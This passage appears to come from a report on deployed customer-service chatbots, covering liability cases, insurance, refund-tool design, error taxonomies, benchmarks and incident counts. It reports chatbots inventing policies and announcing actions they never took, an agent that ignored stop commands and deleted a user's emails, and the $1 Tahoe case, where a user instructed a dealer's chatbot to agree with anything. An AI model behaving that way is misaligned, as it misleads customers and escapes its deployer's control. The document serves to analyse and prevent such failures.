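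The finding of negligence has the least support. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not show whether a language model was involved or how the airline had tested the chatbot. Rivers inferred a lack of care largely from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. In a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed".

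The tribunal compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. It awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. It put the combined price of the tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the cost of the outbound flight at the bereavement fare at $474.23 instead of $464.23. Without these two arithmetic errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

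Air Canada's chatbot misstated when customers could apply for an existing discount, although The Decoder reports that a court ordered the airline to honour a discount the chatbot had invented. The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for a loss caused by carelessness and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The same reasoning would not help a customer who was promised a refund but lost nothing by believing the promise. That customer would need to show that the promise itself was binding.

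Air Canada had to obey the order, but other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's reasoning, though they can find it persuasive. In Canada and similar legal systems, judges must follow decisions of the courts above them, and almost no other decision-makers rank below a small-claims tribunal. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha think South African courts may well reason similarly, although no reported case there had tested the point by October 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026.

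### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke tried out the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Bakke told it to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Bakke then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. Futurism quotes the chatbot's reply as "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies."

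The dealer did not honour the offer and dropped the chatbot, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tested chatbots from the same supplier, Fullpath, and found that they now refused questions unrelated to cars. The Autopian could not confirm that the published screenshots were genuine. The restriction stops customers from using the chatbot to write computer programs, as they had done before, but it does not exclude questions about the price of a Tahoe.

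No court ruled on the $1 deal. In many legal systems, a buyer can't enforce a price they knew was a mistake. Bakke would have had a weak case, since the price was absurd and Bakke had instructed the chatbot to say "legally binding".

The defence of obvious mistake gets harder to use as the promise becomes more plausible. If the kettle shop's chatbot offers a £35 kettle for £28, the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake. A price of £3.50 could be a misplaced decimal point or a clearance price. Air Canada could hardly have argued that a 90-day refund period was absurd, because companies often set such periods.

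### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between devices. Users who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a chatbot and had made up the policy. As the news spread, some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then wrote, "We have no such policy", and later attributed the logouts to a security update, according to eWeek.

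The made-up rule took something away from customers, so they had no promise to enforce, and the company lost business instead. A check that looks only for unapproved discounts would have missed it. The reply also presented a fault as intended behaviour, which could have discouraged users from reporting it. Users might have been more sceptical if they had known that Sam was a chatbot.

### A promise of compensation in Hangzhou

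In June 2025, a Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a general AI app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when Liang corrected it. It then promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang showed it information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

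The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The judgment itself was not public at that time. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), sets out the court's four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent.
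- The company had not used the app to set or convey a promise of this kind.
- Ordinary social expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the app generated.

Liang also argued that the false information had caused a loss. The court treated the app as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. It required companies to take strict care to prevent illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. This company had posted warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval. Liang claimed to have missed a chance to apply and to have spent money on checking the facts and suing, but gave no evidence of either. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable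 for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court also found that the false information had not influenced the application.

| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | On the airline's own website | A general assistant |
| False statement | The airline's refund rule | Another organisation's campus |
| User's response | Bought two tickets | Disputed the answer straight away |
| Evidence of care | None described in the decision | Warnings and retrieval |
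| Proven loss | $650.88 | None |

These differences are enough to explain the opposite results, since both claims depended on fault, reliance and loss. The Hangzhou court also decided whether a chatbot's promise is binding by itself, which the Canadian tribunal did not have to consider.

A shop should be cautious about relying on the Hangzhou ruling. The first of the ruling's four reasons would apply to any chatbot in China, but the others depend on the facts of the case. A shop that tells customers to ask its chatbot about returns is using the chatbot to convey its terms, and customers have much better grounds to believe what the chatbot tells them.

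### Whether the chatbot speaks for the company

An employee's promise can bind a company even if the employee had no permission to make it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the company is bound if its own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the employee had permission. For example, a shop that puts someone behind its returns desk makes that person appear to have authority over returns. This reasoning carries over quite well to chatbots because it concerns what the company did, although a chatbot fits poorly into the law on agents because it is not a person.

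English law may reach a similar result by different reasoning. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a company can't be vicariously liable for a chatbot as it would for an employee, because the chatbot is not a person. It can be liable if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and a court would probably take that view of a chatbot on a business's website. To judge negligence, the taskforce would look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment. Customers can rarely see those decisions, so negligence of this kind could be harder to prove than the claim in *Moffatt*, which rested mainly on the chatbot's false answer.

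According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce's statement is not law, although English judges have adopted earlier ones. The draft excluded contract formation, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains, so it did not address whether a chatbot can conclude a sale.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes a simpler position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This is consistent with the taskforce's position, because consumer law places duties directly on the business. The CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may be able to make the business compensate customers. One of its examples is an AI agent that ignores a shop's extended returns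 period when deciding on refunds.

A German court has rejected the argument that a chatbot acts independently. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot that told users the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification they did not have. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own texts, none of which contained the false claim.

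On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had easily fixed the problem after the complaint with a new prompt instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court said this proved that the company had enough control over the chatbot. It ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs for the association's warning letter. Each further breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The association did not have to show that anyone had lost money, which makes such a case easier to win than a claim like Moffatt's. The court gave permission to appeal.

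A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars the same argument. DLA Piper explains that defendants cannot claim that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### Warnings, and correct information on another page

The law firm Shoosmiths advises companies to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may give inaccurate answers. Such warnings helped the company in Hangzhou, which ran a general assistant and could not check answers about every university. They make less sense for a shop, which knows its own returns policy. The warning would conflict with the chatbot's purpose, as it did with New York's MyCity chatbot. The CMA's guidance requires businesses to answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, and does not offer a warning as an alternative.

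In a May 2026 case about Google's AI Overviews, a Munich court gave such warnings little weight. The overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court held that an overview was a self-contained statement and ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). Google said it would appeal. The publishers were third parties who had never agreed to any such warning, whether or not users obeyed it.

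Few lawyers argue that warnings should have no legal effect. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, considers two extremes. If only the provider's terms and warnings counted, a general disclaimer could remove all responsibility, which would seem odd if a human were paid to give the same detailed legal advice. A provider could also take on new duties just because its chatbot started giving legal advice, if everything the chatbot said counted. A specific warning is easier to defend than a general one. For example, customers who read "The price at checkout is the price you pay" know exactly what to check, and they will see that price before they pay.

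Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Aesthetify also lost, despite arguing that patients would look at the doctors' accurate profiles as well. A link might help more if the chatbot told customers that the linked page set the rules and that they should read it before booking.

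In England, a court could also reduce a careless customer's compensation. The law firm Enyo Law reports that the taskforce accepts this in principle but considers it less likely for a private user than for a business. It would be hard to blame someone for not checking the returns period on a £35 kettle, but a company that orders 5,000 kettles because a chatbot offered a discount should probably ask for written confirmation.

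### Product liability does not cover a lost refund

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer who loses £35 or $650 to a false refund rule has to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law. A customer who is burned after a chatbot tells them to run a kettle dry might have a claim under the directive.

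English law has a similar limit. According to Slaughter and May, strict liability for defective products covers death, injury and damage to private property, and is probably relevant to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product.

### Insurance

One claim of $812 does not threaten an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with many customers. A company that owes 10,000 customers £35 each owes £350,000 in total.

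A standard general liability policy would rarely pay that bill, because it mainly covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for these harms when they arise from generative AI, according to Fenwick. The exclusions matter more when a chatbot defames someone than when it gets a refund rule wrong.

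Errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a business's mistakes cost someone money, is more relevant. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for such policies that mentions "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot", as reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A shop with this exclusion in its policy would probably have to pay a claim like Moffatt's itself.

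It is not clear how many insurers use these exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many had adopted them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might cover AI risks for an extra premium. Older policies that don't mention AI may cover these risks by default.

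Armilla sells chatbot insurance that pays if the chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss", a broker told GARP, an association of risk managers. Under a typical errors and omissions policy, the customer would first have to sue the technology provider. To use chatbot insurance, the deployer needs to define what the chatbot may do.

### Limiting what the chatbot can commit to

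Telling the model in its prompt not to make promises helps but can fail. It is safer to have ordinary software supply the wording of prices and policies. A shop can keep one approved text for each policy and have a program insert it word for word, so that the model only chooses which text the customer needs. The model may still choose the wrong text or add a sentence that contradicts it, much as Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. For questions about money, the shop can send the approved text alone. If no approved text exists, the chatbot should pass the question to staff.

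Blocking particular words is a cruder method. Aesthetify's filter suppresses the word for a medical specialist, but the company had also advertised doctors who really were specialists, so the filter could block a true answer about them.

A refund tool should accept as little input as possible from the chatbot. In a safe design, the chatbot supplies the order number and the reason, and the shop's program looks up the price and purchase date, applies the returns rules, and never refunds more than the customer paid. A customer then cannot get £500 back for a £35 kettle by persuading the chatbot. The chatbot should announce a refund only after the program confirms it.

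Rules in code can't settle every case, such as whether a kettle was already faulty when it arrived. The shop can require staff approval for refunds above a certain amount. As an invented example, suppose it handles 1,000 refund requests a month, worth £40,000 in total, and the chatbot would wrongly approve 2% of them regardless of price. Suppose also that staff catch every mistake in the requests they check.

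| Refunds needing approval | Checks per month | Money wrongly refunded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | £800 |
| Above £100 | 50 | £500 |
| Above £40 | 200 | £320 |

With a £100 threshold, the shop makes 50 checks and saves £300, or £6 per check. Lowering the threshold to £40 adds 150 checks that save only £1.20 each, so if a check costs £3 in staff time, £100 is the better threshold. The calculation changes if people find a trick that works, because they can repeat it just below the threshold. The shop therefore also needs a limit on total refunds per customer and an alert when refunds suddenly rise.

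These limits on the tool do not stop the chatbot from promising money in writing. The CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the conversations and that the business correct prompts quickly when it finds a problem. The shop can also decide in advance to honour plausible promises up to, say, £50, which may cost less than arguing about them. After finding one false promise, it should search its logs for other customers who received the same promise, since many will not yet know it was wrong.

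## Functional errors

A chatbot can also fail to do what a customer asks, such as arrange the return of a kettle, without saying anything false, rude or unauthorised. It may misread the request, lose track of the conversation, or offer to bring in a human agent who never joins. Le Jeune and colleagues classify some of these failures as "interaction disconnect". Such failures seldom make the news, and the shop may never learn of them, because a customer who gives up looks much like one who got an answer.

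### Sorting errors by what the user reads

Researchers classified such errors before most chatbots ran on language models. One scheme from 2015 started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern quantity (how much to say), quality (truth), relevance and manner (clarity). It applied each maxim to four scopes: the single message, the response to the previous message, the wider context, and the world outside the conversation. It left out the combinations that made no sense and added some errors seen in real systems, for a total of 16 types.

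Annotators who used the scheme rarely chose the same label. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, put their agreement at about 0.24. This figure is a kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 60% of messages and chance would give 20%, kappa is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

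The researchers suggest that Grice's maxims were hard to apply because they describe cooperation between people. Conversations with these chatbots broke down so often that neither side behaved as people do with each other. The labels also overlapped. If a customer asked about returning a kettle and the chatbot replied, "Our toasters come in red," an annotator could label the reply an irrelevant response or a non-relevant topic, depending on whether they compared it with the last message or the whole conversation.

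A second scheme from 2015 derived its types from observed errors. Software grouped more than 1,500 comments by researchers on faulty messages into 17 clusters, and each cluster became a type. Annotators agreed with each other more often than under the first scheme, but the types reflected the chatbots of that period and might not fit the errors of later ones.

Higashinaka and colleagues merged the two schemes into 17 new types and distinguished errors of form from errors of content. A response with a form error breaks a visible convention, such as answering a question, while one with a content error has the right form but still fails. The table gives some of the types, with examples from the kettle shop.

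| Scope | Error of form | Error of content |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | Uninterpretable: "Kettlewith the" | Meaningless combination: "Your refund is good at raining." |
| Response | Ignored question: "Can I return it?" "We opened in 1998." | Ignored expectation: "Do you know when my refund will come?" "Yes." |
| Context | Unexplained change of topic: a sudden question about toasters | Repetition: another request for the same order number |
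| Society | Lack of sociality: an insult | Lack of common sense: "Scalds are good, aren't they?" |

To test the new scheme, two experts and ten crowd workers labelled 599 faulty messages from 80 Japanese conversations, using all three schemes.

| Scheme | Agreement, experts | Agreement, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Grice's maxims | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Based on researchers' comments | 0.362 | 0.427 |
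| Integrated | 0.567 | 0.488 |

At least half of the crowd workers agreed on the labels for 507 of the messages under the integrated scheme, compared with 126 under the scheme based on Grice. Much of the gain came from replacing vague labels with ones that annotators could check. For example, many messages previously labelled "unclear intention" became "ignore question", which annotators can check by looking back to see whether there was a question.

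The new scheme kept the category "unclear intention", and annotators still disagreed about when it applied. In one conversation about death and falling, the chatbot suddenly wrote, "Watermelons don't grow on trees." Some annotators saw a change of topic, while others sensed a connection but couldn't tell why the chatbot had mentioned watermelons.

The labelled errors also differed between older and newer chatbots. Self-contradiction made up 27% and 12% of the errors of two newer chatbots that ran on neural networks, but no more than about 2% for three older ones. The researchers also describe wrong information as typical of the newer chatbots, but their figures support this less clearly, because an older chatbot had the highest share, 57%. The sample for each newer chatbot was only ten conversations.

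All five systems were built for casual chat and had no orders to look up or refunds to pay. "I've opened your return" is grammatical, relevant and polite, so the scheme would not flag it even if the chatbot had opened no return. The labels also describe only the symptom, and a shop that wants to repair its chatbot needs to know the cause.

### Telling a model fault from a software fault

Most functional errors can start in either the model or the software around it. That software also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

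| What the customer notices | Possible fault in the model | Possible fault in the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot forgets the order number | The model overlooks it in a long conversation | The software cuts old messages before the model receives them |
| It asks the same question again | The model fails to recognise the answer | A form doesn't save the answer |
| The chat ends early | The model treats "thanks, but…" as a goodbye | The session times out while the customer looks for a receipt |
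| The reply contains garbled text | The model generates an unlikely word | A server picks the wrong words from the model's output |
| A refund never arrives | The model announces it without calling the tool | The tool reports success although the payment failed |
| No person joins the chat | The model doesn't recognise the request for one | The transfer leads to a queue that nobody staffs |

The shop can often find the cause if it keeps the exact text the model received and a record of every tool call. If the order number was in the text, the model failed to use it. If the number was missing, a better model would also have asked for it, so paying for one would not fix the problem.

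The same records help diagnose errors in the chatbot's actions. If the chatbot announces a refund and the log contains no call to the refund tool, the model made the claim up. If the log shows a call to the exchange tool instead, the model picked the wrong tool, perhaps because the developer described the two in nearly the same words.

Fixing one functional error can cause another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a journalist spent two hours in 2023 trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of sessions. This makes such prolonged failures less likely, but it also cuts off people whose long conversations are going well.

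### Three bugs behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, bugs in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributes the decline entirely to these bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | What users could notice | Began | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often in follow-up messages too | August 5 | September 4, on most platforms by September 16 |
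| A setting corrupted the output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
| Software chose the next word from a faulty list | Inconsistent answers to the same prompt | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both dates) | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another |

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in far more text at once. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers caused many more requests to go to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

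About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 100 would have a 55% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

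The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs in the context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting.

The third bug also affected the choice of token. Sorting every possible token by probability is slow, so the software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable ones. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and leave out the most probable token. After "You can return the kettle within 30", for instance, the software might leave out "days" and choose a less probable word.

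In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared because two parts of the program calculated with different precision and ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround, which also hid the fault in the fast method. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of the disappearing tokens. The fault in the fast method then began to affect users.

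Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only when they persisted and grew late in the month. Its standard tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons, especially those nobody had reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine server change.

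The compiler fault was the hardest to pin down. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on TPUs. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records it as resolved on September 17.

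The company now checks for unexpected characters before it releases new server software, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the live system. It also replaced the fast method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

A shop that rents a model can't see faults like these. Its chatbot may get worse even though the shop has changed nothing, while another shop with the same model and prompt has no trouble because it uses a different cloud service. The corrupted output, for example, did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. A shop could send the model a fixed set of test questions every day, but if 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, it would need about 370 requests for a 95% chance that at least one did, and the answer to that request might still look acceptable.

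### Success once and success every time

An intermittent fault may barely change an average score. Customers expect a chatbot that handles a return one day to handle a similar one the next, so a test of customer service should repeat each task.

In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, introduced τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer service chatbots. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging an item, and reveals the details over several messages. The chatbot being tested has a policy to follow and tools that can change a fictional shop's or airline's database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and for some tasks also checks that the replies contained certain information. A chatbot fails if it says it has made the exchange but hasn't changed the database. The method is weaker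 when the correct outcome is to change nothing, because a chatbot can sometimes pass without helping.

The test's main measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that the chatbot succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It is much stricter than the similarly named pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then:

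pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So a chatbot with a 90% success rate would get through eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time.

Testers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. They then work out the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, C(9, 8) is 9 and C(10, 8) is 45, so the estimate is 20%. This is well below 43% because one task gives only a rough estimate. Some other tasks with the same true success rate will have ten successes in ten runs and score 100%, and the average over many such tasks is 43%.

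Real results usually differ from the simple calculation because some tasks are harder than others. All three chatbots below have an average success rate of 90%.

| Tasks | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half always succeed, and half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
| 90% always succeed, and 10% always fail | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^8 is higher when the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, and it can be no higher than that average. In the 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks per attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was under 25%, which was poor but still many times higher than 2%.

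Shared causes of failure have a similar effect. If a faulty server handles all eight of a customer's attempts, they tend to fail together. This leaves more customers with no failures than if the same number of failures were scattered among them.

A shop should look at both numbers because the right repair depends on them. The chatbot in the last row fails the same tasks every time, so the shop can identify those tasks and send them to staff. The chatbot in the first row can fail on any task, so the shop needs to check each action instead, for example by confirming that the order system has recorded a return before telling the customer.

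Models have improved a great deal on these tests. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor in which the customer must also act, for example by changing a phone's settings. Even at that rate, pass^8 would be only about 90% if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard. Real customers are also less orderly than simulated ones. They send incomplete messages, upload the wrong receipt, or return the next day expecting the chatbot to remember them.

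### When no person takes over

No chatbot completes every task, so customers need a way to reach a person who can help. For a handover to work, the chatbot has to detect that it can't complete a task, the software has to transfer the conversation, and a staff member has to be available. That person needs the transcript and the authority to fix the problem, or the customer has to start again.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and chatbots, and found 42 in which someone recognised a problem but failed to stop the system, override it or bring in a person. This count is a poor measure of how often customers fail to reach staff, because journalists rarely report an unanswered request for a human, and most of the cases they describe concern a system that wouldn't stop. An Australian telecommunications company's bot, for example, kept sending technicians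 out by mistake while employees tried to halt it. In another case, an agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and ignored commands sent from a phone. More than 200 emails were permanently lost before the user could reach a computer and end the program.

The researchers argue that such failures depend on how a company sets the system up as well as on the model. An error that is harmless in a chat window can be destructive when the same model has access to an inbox. They also found that the control that finally worked was often outside the conversation, such as a second device or an administrator. A shop can apply this by giving customers a button that reaches staff without the model's help, because a chatbot that misunderstands other requests may also misunderstand a typed request for a person.

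Companies sometimes find that they still need the staff they planned to replace with a bot. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone lines. The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank admitted that its assessment of the jobs had been wrong and apologised. It had misjudged how much work would remain for staff, but this does not show how well the bot handled the calls it took.

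In June 2024, McDonald's told franchisees that it was ending a trial of automated drive-through ordering, developed with IBM, at more than 100 restaurants. Customers had posted videos in which the system added items they hadn't ordered. The videos don't show how often this happened, and McDonald's said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. Handing an order over to a person is easier at a drive-through than in an online shop with no phone line, because an employee is a few metres away and the customer sees the order before paying.

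### New York City's proposed rule

The rule that New York City proposed in October 2026 targets customer service "doom loops", which the city says waste time and cause financial harm, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). According to Sundaram, Samuel Levine, head of the city's consumer protection department, told reporters that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI could make this worse. *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), from the campaign group Protect Borrowers, says the city cited research the group had done with a centre at Columbia Law School.

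The rule covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots, as Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes. This makes sense, because a customer stuck in a loop has the same problem whether a language model or an old phone menu caused it.

According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), if a business offers no route to a person, New York City presumes that it is engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice, but the business may try to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. Some less detailed coverage makes this duty sound stricter. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026), for example, describes a requirement to connect people quickly with a human agent when a chatbot can't help.

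When nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives, including a phone number, an email address, the hours when staff are working, and a callback with a stated time for the answer. The kettle shop could therefore run its chatbot without staff at night, provided it took a message or told customers when to return. This helps small businesses that can't staff a line around the clock, but an email address is of little use if nobody answers the emails.

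The proposal would also affect how companies measure success. Many judge a chatbot by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up counts as a success on this measure. According to a summary of the article on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, businesses would have to count both the interactions resolved without a transfer and those involving customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

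Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a week, each with a different customer, and 800 end without a transfer, so containment is 80%. If 250 of those 800 customers return within 72 hours with the same problem, the chatbot solved at most 55% of the problems at the first attempt. The true share may be lower, because some customers give up without returning.

The required logs would show which customers reached a person and which only joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether that person then paid the refund. The public could comment on the proposal until December 2026.

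## How incidents are classified and counted

Researchers study AI failures using collections of public cases, such as the $1 car sale and DPD's swearing chatbot, which they sort into categories and count. The categories help a deployer decide what to test. The counts depend on how each team defined its categories and on which failures became public, so they leave out a customer who gives up on the kettle shop's chatbot without leaving a public record.

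### How Giskard chose 68 conversations

RealHarm, which Le Jeune and colleagues published in April 2025, fits the subject of deployed chatbots better than broader collections do, because every case is a text conversation that could have harmed the deployer. The researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems. They reviewed over 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites, and kept 68. A case had to meet three conditions:

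- The system took in text and produced text, with no person secretly writing the replies.
- Credible evidence existed, such as plausible screenshots or confirmation by a reliable news organisation, and all or much of the conversation was public.
- The failure could harm the deployer, however slightly.

The second condition makes the cases easy to check, but it favours failures that a screenshot can capture over those that rarely produce one, such as a chatbot cancelling the wrong order without telling the customer.

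The corrected version that accompanies each conversation began as a language model's draft, which the researchers then edited.

They also sorted the failures into ten categories of hazard. The examples here come from the fictional kettle shop.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | False or misleading information | A made-up 60-day returns period |
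| Interaction disconnect | Replies that don't fit the conversation | A third request for the same order number |
| Operational disruption | A user compromises the system, which then breaks the deployer's rules | A promise of £500 to someone who told the chatbot to accept any offer |
| Brand-damaging conduct | Replies that hurt the company's image | "Our kettles are rubbish." |
| Unsettling interaction | Emotional, aggressive or overly personal replies | "It hurts me that you want to send it back." |
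| Violence and toxicity | Encouraging violence, or abusive language | An insult |
| Bias and discrimination | Prejudice or unfair treatment | A joke about the customer's nationality |
| Criminal conduct | Encouraging illegal or unethical acts | Advice on returning a stolen kettle for cash |
| Privacy violation | Disclosing personal information | A stranger's address |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | Missing a danger to someone at risk | A returns form in reply to a report of a serious burn |

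Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the cases, followed by interaction disconnect and operational disruption at roughly 10% each. The categories overlap a good deal. DPD's chatbot, which swore and criticised the company, would fit three of them. In the published definitions and examples, bad language appears under both operational disruption and toxicity, and criticism of the company appears under brand damage.

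The researchers gave each case only one label for harm to the deployer, based on the most serious consequence for the business. Reputational damage accounted for 87% of cases, legal liability for just over 10%, and financial loss for two cases. One of these two was an error by Google's chatbot Bard in a promotional video, which the researchers link to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

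The 87% figure is partly a result of the method. The collection includes only public failures, and most of those damage someone's reputation. The severity scale also depends on publicity, since coverage in major international media is enough to make an incident "high" and coverage in local or specialist media makes it "medium". Giving each incident a single label also hides smaller losses. Air Canada, for example, lost money, a legal case and some of its reputation over a single chatbot reply.

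The paper doesn't define the causes it assigns (76% model flaws, 15% intentional abuse and 9% technical flaws), and outsiders often can't tell which applies. When DPD's chatbot swore, the company blamed an error after a system update, which suggests a technical flaw. But the customer was goading the chatbot, which suggests abuse, and the model wrote the swear words, so a model flaw is also possible.

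The figures for what happened after an incident also vary in reliability. Anyone can see when a chatbot has been shut down, so the 12% figure for complete shutdowns is fairly reliable. The 69% with no reported change may include companies that fixed the fault without announcing it.

### Two promises in one category

In the $1 Tahoe and Air Canada bereavement fare cases, a chatbot promised something its deployer had not approved. The table applies the RealHarm rules to both cases and lists the harms that Le Jeune and colleagues associate with each.

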